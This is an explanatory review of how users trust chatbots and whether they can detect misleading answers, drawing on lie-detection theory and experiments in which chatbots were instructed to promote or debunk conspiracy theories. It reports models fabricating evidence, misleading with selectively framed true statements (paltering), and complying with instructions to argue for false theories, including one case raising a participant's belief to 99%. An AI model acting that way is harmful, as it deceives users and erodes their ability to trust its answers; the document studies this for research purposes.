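# Trust, perceived informativeness and whether users can tell when a chatbot is misleading them

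## What it means to trust, rely on and be misled by a chatbot

Chatbots built on large language models answer almost any question fluently, but some of their answers are false, and people accept many of the false ones. Researchers have offered several explanations, chiefly that users trust AI too readily, that a detailed answer makes them feel informed, and that a friendly chatbot feels like a partner. To test these explanations, researchers have to measure trust separately from the behaviour it might explain, and a user's ability to spot false claims separately from a general tendency to agree with the chatbot.

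In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise an academic paper he had written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually reports on poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol. Nobody measured memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and Illingworth admits in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that he caught the invention only because he had written the paper. Nothing in the wording would have helped another reader decide whether to accept the figure, check it or ignore it.

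### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these uses with a model from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. For chatbots, trust is the expectation that one can depend on the system's statements or advice, and reliance is adopting its answer or acting on its advice.

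On this account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to configure a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad security advice. One participant who had never configured a firewall followed the instructions while reporting "little confidence in their correctness". The set-up encouraged this reliance, because participants had no internet access and were told in the task descriptions to act on the chatbot's advice.

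Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they trusted human experts such as teaching assistants more than AI systems, but they took their questions to AI because asking a person could be embarrassing.

Neither a trust score nor a count of accepted answers shows whether users were wise to rely on a chatbot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A user who avoids both can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. This requires more than calibration, which means matching one's reliance to how often a source is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a user accepts a random 70% of its answers. The user's reliance is calibrated overall, but the user still accepts 70% of the wrong answers.

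Susceptibility to being misled is how far a person's beliefs or answers move toward a chatbot's false claim. Measuring beliefs can give a different result from measuring answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded both whether participants ended up with the assistant's answer to a two-choice question and how far their confidence shifted toward it. Counting only switched answers would miss someone who kept the right answer but whose confidence in it fell from 80% to 20%, a shift of 30 points on the study's scale, which halves the raw change.

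### How researchers take the ratings

Researchers measure most of the attitudes discussed here with questionnaire ratings. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured trust with one statement, "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) once before the conversation and once after. A single item is quick and easy to repeat, but this one covers a whole class of products rather than the assistant the person has just used. It also doesn't distinguish doubts about competence from doubts about honesty.

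Longer scales measure more aspects of trust. The questionnaire in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) has twelve statements, also on a 1–7 scale. Five express suspicion, for instance that the system is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded way, and seven express confidence or familiarity. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-item version that predicted people's intention to rely on a system, but intention is one step before behaviour in Lee and See's chain. Jones and colleagues' exit survey also measured intention, with an item on how likely participants would be to follow the advisor in a real situation.

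Costello and colleagues measured perceived informativeness, the user's own sense of how much new or useful information the chatbot gave, by asking "To what extent did the AI provide information you had not heard before?" on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured perceived collaborativeness on a five-point scale from "extremely adversarial" to "extremely collaborative". Fabrication can raise the informativeness score, because few people will have heard an invented fact before. A chatbot that argues against what someone half believes may seem adversarial however politely it is worded, so the collaborativeness score may partly reflect which side the chatbot took.

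Information density, by contrast, is the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, in a message or conversation. It is counted from the transcript, not reported by the user. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted such claims in some 91,000 persuasive conversations using GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers. In a validation test, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the fact-checkers'. A reply that lists ten well-known facts about the moon landing is dense, though a reader may rate it as containing nothing new. If a reply instead makes a single claim, about a made-up memo on a faked landing, its density is one, but a reader may give it a nine for novelty.

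Claim densities from different studies are rarely directly comparable because the studies use different units. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports about 37 claims per conversation for an unconstrained chatbot and about 12 for a constrained one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per chatbot message, and its data (12,681 claims in 1,500 conversations) work out to about 8.5 per conversation.

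### Error, instructed falsehood and paltering

A misleading chatbot is one whose output moves users toward false beliefs, which can happen in several ways. The invented 27% was an error that nobody had set the chatbot up to produce. So were the answers to "Who is the Pope?" that journalists received when testing AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public media organisations. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the outdated answer "Francis" after Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

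A deceptive chatbot is one that someone has told or trained to argue for a false claim, a practice called instructed falsehood. Jones and colleagues assigned GPT-4.5 an answer to defend and explicitly authorised it to use false information. Lit and colleagues altered the model itself with example replies, including one that recommended passwords of three or four characters. "Deceptive" here describes what people instructed or optimised the system to do, without implying anything about its inner motives.

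Paltering is the selective use of true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues produced it almost by accident in an experiment where they instructed GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate claims. An automated fact-check scored its claims at 90 out of 100 on average, as accurate as those of the version arguing against conspiracies, but participants' belief in the theory still rose somewhat. A user who looked up each statement would have found few errors.

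Even careful readers have trouble agreeing on where paltering occurs. Jones and colleagues had two people label transcripts for deceptive tactics. One label was for fabricated claims and faulty reasoning, and another was for misleading facts and omissions, such as bringing up the Coriolis effect without saying that it is negligible in the case at hand. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.76 for false statements but only 0.36 for misleading ones. Counts of paltering are therefore less reliable than counts of falsehoods.

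Honest errors and deception can look the same to a user, but they call for different responses. Someone who suspects an honest error has reason to check the one doubtful claim, while someone who suspects deception has reason to discount everything the chatbot says, including the parts that check out. For this reason, the exit survey in Jones and colleagues' experiments had separate items on how likely it was that the advisor had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer.

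### Cause, correlate or result

Suppose a survey finds that people who trust AI more also believe more of a chatbot's false claims. Trust may have caused the belief, or something else, perhaps knowing little about the subject, may have raised both. It is also possible that the persuasive conversation came first and increased the user's trust. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations, and researchers can distinguish between them only through the design of the study.

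To show that trust makes people accept a false claim, an experiment has to change their trust, by random assignment, before they see the claim. Jones and colleagues came close. They randomly assigned participants to discuss four questions with an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never, then looked at whose answer prevailed on a fifth. Any difference between the groups is an effect of the assistant's track record. It is less certain to be an effect of trust, because participants can learn that an advisor's answers tend to be wrong with little or no change in their attitude towards it, a possibility that Jones and colleagues raise themselves.

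Studies often vary a feature of the chatbot, measure users' trust and estimate how much of the feature's effect on reliance passes through trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) does this for a chatbot's warmth, among other features. Such a mediation analysis can show that the data are consistent with trust linking the feature to reliance. But the researchers don't assign participants their level of trust, so a third factor could have raised both trust and reliance.

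Measuring trust before participants use the chatbot lets researchers test whether trust correlates with susceptibility, but not whether it causes it. The conversation cannot have produced trust that already existed, but people who arrive with high trust differ from others in many ways, and those differences could explain the correlation. Researchers also do not always measure baseline trust beforehand. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats trust in chatbots as a baseline trait, yet its ratings were collected after the experiment, when the chatbot's performance could already have affected them.

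To show that a chatbot's behaviour affects trust, researchers randomise that behaviour and measure trust before and after the conversation. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. If trust changes more in one group than in the other, the direction of the argument caused the difference. A rise in both groups is weaker evidence that the chatbot affected trust, because those experiments had no group without a conversation.

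Records of real use differ from all these designs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a log preserves what users typed next but reveals little about their private beliefs and later decisions. Researchers can see people question an answer or carry on as if it were true, but they have to infer trust. The three roles can also overlap, since a conversation might raise trust, and that trust might then make the user more likely to accept the next false claim.

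### Telling true from false, and simply agreeing

A user who accepts most of a chatbot's false claims may be bad at spotting them, or may accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, gives each tendency its own number. Treat "accept" as the response and take two proportions, the share of true claims the user accepts and the share of false claims the user accepts. Then

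d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Discrimination, or d′, is zero for a user who accepts true and false claims equally often, and it grows as the gap between the two rates widens. Acceptance bias, or c, is negative for a user who leans toward accepting claims, whether true or false, and positive for one who leans toward rejecting them.

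Suppose a hypothetical user accepts 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones. The z values are 0.84 and 0.52, so d′ is 0.32 and c is −0.68, which means the user has little ability to tell true claims from false ones and readily accepts both. After a warning appears above the chat window, the user accepts 60% of true claims and 47% of false ones. The z values fall to 0.25 and −0.08, so d′ is 0.33 and c is −0.09.

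| Invented case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| After the warning | 60% | 47% | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| A warning that sharpened judgement | 80% | 47% | 0.92 | −0.38 |

The warning made the user more sceptical of everything but hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones. Acceptance of false claims fell by 23 points, which would look like a success to someone who looked only at those claims. The last row shows what a real improvement would look like, with the same fall in acceptance of false claims and no change for true ones.

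Whether blanket scepticism helps depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If half of its claims are false, the warning raises the share of claims the user judges correctly from 55% to about 57%. If only one claim in ten is false, the warning lowers that share from 75% to 59%, because the user now rejects so many true claims.

Researchers who show people only false claims can measure how often people are misled, but they cannot separate poor discrimination from a general readiness to agree. Including true claims also lets them look for a truth advantage, which is the extra persuasive success of a true claim over a false one when the same kind of source argues for both. The same formulas apply to judgements about whole assistants, where the two proportions are the shares of honest and deceptive assistants that users accept as honest.

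## What theories of trust and lie detection predict

Psychologists developed most of the relevant theories by studying how people judge other people, so the theories need some adapting before they apply to chatbots. Some concern how readily people accept what they hear, and others concern how well people tell true statements from false ones. They make different predictions about what happens when a chatbot argues for something false.

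### Trust in the source

The oldest of these ideas is that people believe a claim more readily when they trust its source. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested this with students in a Yale history course, who first rated the trustworthiness of many authors and publications. Five days later, the students read four short articles. Some read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

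Opinions shifted toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases (shifts toward it minus shifts away) when the named source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. But the source had no detectable effect on how well the students learned the facts. They answered 84.0% of quiz questions correctly when the source was credible and 81.5% when it was not.

If chatbots work the same way, a false answer should change people's opinions more when it is attributed to an assistant they already trust, but they should remember its details equally well whatever the name. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same transcript under randomly assigned assistant names. The original study had no neutral source, so the difference in opinion change could reflect distrust of Pravda more than trust in Oppenheimer, as Hovland and Weiss were inclined to think. On that view, people who outright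 distrust a chatbot would be harder to mislead, but those who trust it moderately would be misled about as easily as those who trust it a great deal.

Even the protection that distrust offers may not last. Four weeks later, agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the less credible ones had risen by 7.4, which closed the gap. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously linked it to its source. A sceptical user might likewise dismiss a chatbot's claim at first but partly believe it a month later. The main analysis covered only 61 students, though, and the effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did.

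A chatbot may also gain credibility just from being a machine. Sundar and Kim (2019) studied the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective and trustworthy than people. In their experiment, 160 people made airline reservations through either a machine agent or a human one. Those who held the belief more strongly were more willing to give the machine their credit card details, but no more willing to give them to the human. If the same pattern holds for false claims, belief in machine objectivity, measured beforehand, should predict whether people accept a false claim labelled "AI", but not whether they accept the same text under a person's name. A chatbot that jokes and sympathises might weaken the effect by leading users to judge it as they would a person.

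Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, set out in full in 1986, predicts when such impressions should matter. People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route and judge it mainly by the strength of its arguments. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and go by simple cues, such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. When the exam would not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak, but when it would, the quality of the arguments mattered more.

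Trust and information density should therefore have the most influence on users who care or know little about the question. Thinking hard offers limited protection, because an invented statistic can look like a strong argument. A user on the central route may study it closely and still find nothing wrong.

### Belief by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it doesn't occur to them that a message might be false. He considers this default useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie.

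The theory predicts that people who have no reason to think about lying will detect almost no lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of research assistants who pose as fellow participants in experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them. When a researcher asks people whether someone is lying, the question brings the possibility to mind, and accuracy rises to slightly better than chance.

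Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, estimated how accurately people detect lies when prompted to look for them. They pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies, and the mean d′ was 0.24. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to recognize fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). The studies thus differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and little in how well they could tell lies from truths. Levine describes the same trade-off for warnings, which improve accuracy on lies, reduce it on truths and leave the average about the same.

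In Bond and DePaulo's comparisons, people who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speaker, so chatbot users are not necessarily at a disadvantage because they can't hear a voice. People who talked with the speaker judged the speaker more truthful than onlookers did, but were no better at detecting lies. Police officers and other professionals did no better than non-professionals when both groups judged the same messages.

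Truth-default theory predicts that few chatbot users will raise the possibility of deception unprompted, and that a general warning will make them less likely to believe any claim, true or false. It also implies that experiments in which users are asked after every message whether the chatbot is honest will overestimate how much deception people notice in ordinary use. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) suggest in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that smooth, human-like conversation helps keep users from thinking about deception, although their position paper reports no experiment.

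The theory also gives reason to doubt that paying closer attention to a chatbot's manner would help users detect deception. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes the number of details in an account, which is only a cue, from what the details mean and whether they fit with other known facts. He warns that confident, friendly people who give detailed accounts are not always honest. Many chatbots write this way. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception. If these findings apply to chatbots, warmth and detail should make a chatbot more believable without helping users tell honest answers from misleading ones, while checking its claims against outside evidence should help them do so.

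### Vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. They reject the idea that people trust by default, pointing out that someone who becomes critical only in suspicious circumstances would already need some vigilance to recognise them. They compare this vigilance to how people walk down a crowded street, trusting one another not to collide but also keeping watch, mostly without being aware of it.

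Part of the dispute is about an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal saying whether it was true or false. Those distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, suggesting that people believe a statement first and need extra effort to doubt it. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to make that effort, because nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

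If people are always vigilant, users should scrutinise a chatbot's claim more when a false claim would have consequences for them, even if nothing has made them suspicious. If belief is the default, as Levine argues, high stakes should make little difference until something triggers doubt.

Sperber and colleagues argue that people assess both the source, for competence and good intentions, and the content, for consistency with what they already believe. If a trusted source contradicts a belief the listener holds with confidence, the listener has to trust the source less or hold the belief less firmly. A user who knows a subject well should therefore reject a chatbot's false claim about it and may trust the chatbot less afterwards, in which case the conversation would have caused the change in trust. On an unfamiliar subject, the false claim contradicts nothing the user knows, so comparing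 it with existing beliefs doesn't reveal that it is false.

A speaker can also get past a listener's vigilance by arguing. The speaker offers premises the listener will accept and lets the listener draw the conclusion, so the listener doesn't have to take the conclusion on trust. This is often a legitimate way for people to persuade a doubter, but a deceptive chatbot can make up the premises. A user who would never believe a moon landing was faked just because a chatbot said so might still believe that a certain memo exists, and then find it reasonable to conclude that the landing was faked.

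Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare truth-default theory with another rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people combine the available information by Bayesian reasoning. They find that the two theories propose very different mental processes but predict much of the same behaviour. A simple count of accepted falsehoods will therefore not show which theory is right.

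### Whether truth should win in conversation

The theories disagree most sharply about the truth advantage. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that reasoning serves mainly to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments, so that listeners are convinced only when they should be. People look for support for what they already think. Mercier suggests in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that this is hazardous for someone reasoning alone but can be an efficient division of labour in an argument, where the other party looks for the flaws. On this view people are far from gullible, and it should be easier for a chatbot to argue them into a true belief than a false one. The advantage should be largest when users know the subject and argue back.

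Source credibility gives true claims no advantage over false ones. Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of each article, which used essentially the same facts to reach opposite conclusions, and they could attribute either version to a trusted source. Truth-default theory predicts little or no advantage for the truth among unsuspecting users, because they accept true and false claims alike. The elaboration likelihood model predicts an advantage only when users think carefully and the true side has visibly better arguments. A chatbot that is free to invent evidence can make the false side's arguments look just as good.

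A fair comparison of true and false claims needs people who are undecided at the start, because someone who is already 80% sure of the truth can move only 20 points toward it but 80 points away. If true claims were no more persuasive than false ones on an obscure topic, that would not refute Mercier, since the participants may have known nothing to check the arguments against. A better test of his view is whether the advantage of true claims grows with users' knowledge. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts should also help the true side, though a chatbot can still mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering.

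Listeners' vigilance can also keep speakers honest, because people have reputations to lose. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of this vigilance. The effect depends on listeners finding out, at least sometimes, that someone has misled them, and a chatbot user may never find out.

### What agreement can reveal about an adviser

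Bond and DePaulo note that the psychologist Paul Ekman attributes poor lie detection partly to inadequate feedback about errors. Probability theory shows how much this matters. If a user answers a series of two-option questions and sees the chatbot's answer to each, but never learns which answers were correct, the user can observe only whether the chatbot's answers match their own.

Let p be the probability that the adviser is right and q the probability that the user is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), because a two-option question has only one wrong answer. So

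agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

The second form multiplies the adviser's accuracy by how far the user is from guessing. If q is 0.5, that factor is zero and the agreement rate is 50% whatever p is. A user who is guessing therefore agrees equally often with a perfect adviser and one that is always wrong, and can't tell them apart however many questions there are.

| User is right | Agrees with an always-right adviser | Agrees with an always-wrong adviser | Shift in odds from one disagreement |
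|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

The user who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to disagree with the always-wrong adviser as with the always-right one, so a single disagreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is always wrong by nine. The user who is right 60% of the time would need about 27 questions, on average, to gather evidence that strong. Users who know less therefore take longer to recognise a bad adviser, even though they need good advice more.

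Baseline trust slows learning further. Suppose the 90% user begins 95% sure that the adviser is the always-right one. The user should still be 68% sure after one disagreement, and 19% sure after a second. Users also have to know how accurate they are. One who is guessing but feels 90% certain will treat every disagreement as strong evidence against the adviser. Good and bad advisers disagree with this user equally often, so the user will come to distrust both.

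Ground-truth feedback removes the dependence on q, because one answer known to be wrong rules out an always-right adviser, even for a user who was guessing. Without feedback, the formula gives a benchmark for experiments on whether people learn which adviser to trust. It assumes that the user settles on an answer before seeing the adviser's. It also assumes that the user and adviser do not share misconceptions, since a user who believes the same myth as the adviser will take their agreement as confirmation.

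The model also leaves out the content of the chatbot's arguments, which can make misleading answers easier or harder to detect. A user with no idea of the answer may notice that the chatbot has contradicted itself or made a mistake about a side detail the user knows. But a persuasive argument can convince the user of the wrong answer, and the user then no longer has the disagreement as a reason to distrust the chatbot.

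## Conversations in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories

If people judge arguments well, it should be easier for a chatbot to talk them out of a false belief than into one. The early evidence covered only talking people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence. Belief fell by 20% on average, and Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, reports that participants were nearly as sceptical two months later. In a sample of 128 of the chatbot's claims, 99.2% were true and none were false, as Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. The method also works on theories about events that are still unfolding, according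 to Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

These studies did not test what happens when the chatbot argues for the conspiracy theory instead. Costello and colleagues first reported three experiments on this question, with 2,724 Americans, in January 2026. In July they released a revised version under a new title, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). It changed some of the earlier figures and added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 people.

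### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited US adults online and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that each description showed real uncertainty and restated the theory in one sentence. Participants then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. This range left room for belief to rise or fall, and it avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in much more than their opinion of one theory.

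The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk with either a promoting chatbot, which argued that the theory was true, or a debunking chatbot, which argued that it was false. In every experiment but the third, the instructions allowed both chatbots to invent evidence. The participant's description served as the opening message, so the chatbot could start from that person's reasons for believing or doubting the theory. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation in the first three experiments lasted between five and six minutes. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form stated that the information might not be accurate.

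Costello and colleagues did not include a control group that had a neutral conversation, because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Researchers can compare the two chatbots without such a group, but they would need one to isolate how much each chatbot raised or lowered belief.

An automated fact-checker with web access classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the debunking chatbot was nearly always arguing for the correct conclusion. Its supporting evidence could still be false, because it too was allowed to make things up.

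### Belief moved about as far in both directions

The first experiment used a variant of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, with an instruction to use only accurate claims in its arguments.

| Chatbot | Participants | Belief change, promoting | Belief change, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
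|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

These figures are from the July version. The January version gave belief changes of +13.7 for the promoting chatbot in the first experiment, and +4.8 and −11.2 in the third. The others were the same in both versions.

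In the first experiment, the promoting chatbot moved belief 1.5 points further than the debunking one, but this difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion. So if debunking had any advantage in average belief change, it was probably no more than a point. The second experiment is less precise and is consistent with an advantage of up to 3.6 points for debunking.

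GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the variant without safeguards. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence. The participant was soon writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", and was 99% confident in the theory afterwards.

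Few people shifted by 40 points or more, and those who did more often moved toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked with the debunking chatbot shifted that far, against 7% of those who talked with the promoting one. The promoting chatbot more often produced small shifts, which suggests that it persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking chatbot persuaded fewer people to give the theory up. The scale may account for part of this gap, because average belief started at about 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

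On average, the results go against the prediction that truth should win in conversation. They fit better with the elaboration likelihood model, because a chatbot that can invent evidence need not make visibly worse arguments. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check facts during a conversation, but the experiments did not ask participants which of the chatbot's claims they thought were false. Some participants may have spotted a false claim and still found the rest convincing.

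### An instruction to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told both chatbots to be accurate and truthful as well as persuasive. The chatbot that debunked conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before, but the one that promoted them lost roughly two-thirds of its effect.

The constrained chatbot raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 for the unconstrained standard model. In 14.8% of its conversations it did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. A reading of 60 of these conversations showed that it often began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory, but belief rose by only 64% as much as with the standard model, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the conversations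 in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory. Their figures suggest that these explain a little under half of the difference, because belief would still have risen by only 7 to 8 points if the chatbot had argued for the theory every time with the same success.

Part of debunking's lead came from conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory when asked, and a more obedient model would remove only that part. When Costello and colleagues compared conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory with debunking conversations in which it would have done so if asked, debunking was still ahead, but by only 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero.

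There are two further reasons for caution. The January abstract described all three experiments as preregistered, but according to the July version, the researchers did not register the third separately and consider all its results exploratory. Participants were also not randomly assigned between the second and third experiments. Those in the third were about ten years younger on average, although age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

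### Misleading people with true statements

Under the accuracy instruction, the promoting chatbot mostly paltered, meaning that it misled people with true statements. It picked out suggestive facts, left out their context or placed true claims side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Its claims supporting the theory scored 85.6 out of 100 on the automated fact-check, compared with 89.9 for the debunking chatbot's claims (in the January version, both scored about 90). Only about one in seventeen of the promoting chatbot's supporting claims was clearly false.

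Paltering also accounted for much of the persuasion when the chatbot was free to lie. Most of the promoting chatbot's claims were accurate in all three experiments. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all promoting conversations. The researchers did not control which conversations were accurate, so the theories in that quarter may simply have had more suggestive facts to draw on. But the result shows that a chatbot can move people substantially toward a false conclusion without making many false statements.

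Other studies have found that chatbots slant true information without being told to deceive. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision. One prompt asked for a neutral summary of the facts, and the other gave the model a role in an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to take up a financial product. Models given a goal still included over 98% of the unfavourable facts, but they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often, and all 12 configurations used wording that suited the goal better. For example, they could describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

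A reader who checked such a summary for errors and omissions would usually find nothing wrong. But the study scored the text and did not measure whether it changed readers' beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a video game character whose deceptions relied on true statements and framing 95.8% of the time.

Ordinary training can make paltering more common. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They tested two Llama models as shopping assistants that knew more about the products than the customer did. After the training, evaluators were more satisfied with the answers, but paltering increased by 57.8% and became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked. The estimated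 harm from paltering to the quality of evaluators' choices almost doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

These estimates depend on labels that people apply inconsistently. Human raters in the same study agreed only slightly more than chance on which answers contained each kind of misleading language, and Jones and colleagues' raters also struggled to agree about misleading facts. Liang and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and it matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. The models tested were also small and are now old, so the estimates may not apply to current chatbots.

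### Four newer models

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. All four had their normal safeguards, and their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when promoting | Belief change after promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
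| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini also worked well as debunkers, lowering belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points. As with GPT-4o, neither arguing for conspiracy theories nor arguing against them consistently changed belief more. The shifts were mostly larger than in the earlier experiments, but the four models also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as much as the standard GPT-4o.

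Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok, yet it produced the largest average rise in belief in conspiracy theories. The models' margins of error overlap, and three models are too few to show that making fewer false claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. But the results give no sign that a chatbot needs to fill its answers with falsehoods to persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

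When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, declined outright in 15.6% and complied in about one in five. The abstract summarizes this as having "almost entirely refused". On average, GPT-5.2 reduced belief in the theories. The experiment shows that a capable model can resist this kind of instruction under its normal safeguards, but three others from the same period did not.

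### From private belief to public posts

Someone who comes to partly believe a theory may still not want to share it. Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models then scored how strongly each post argued for or against the theory.

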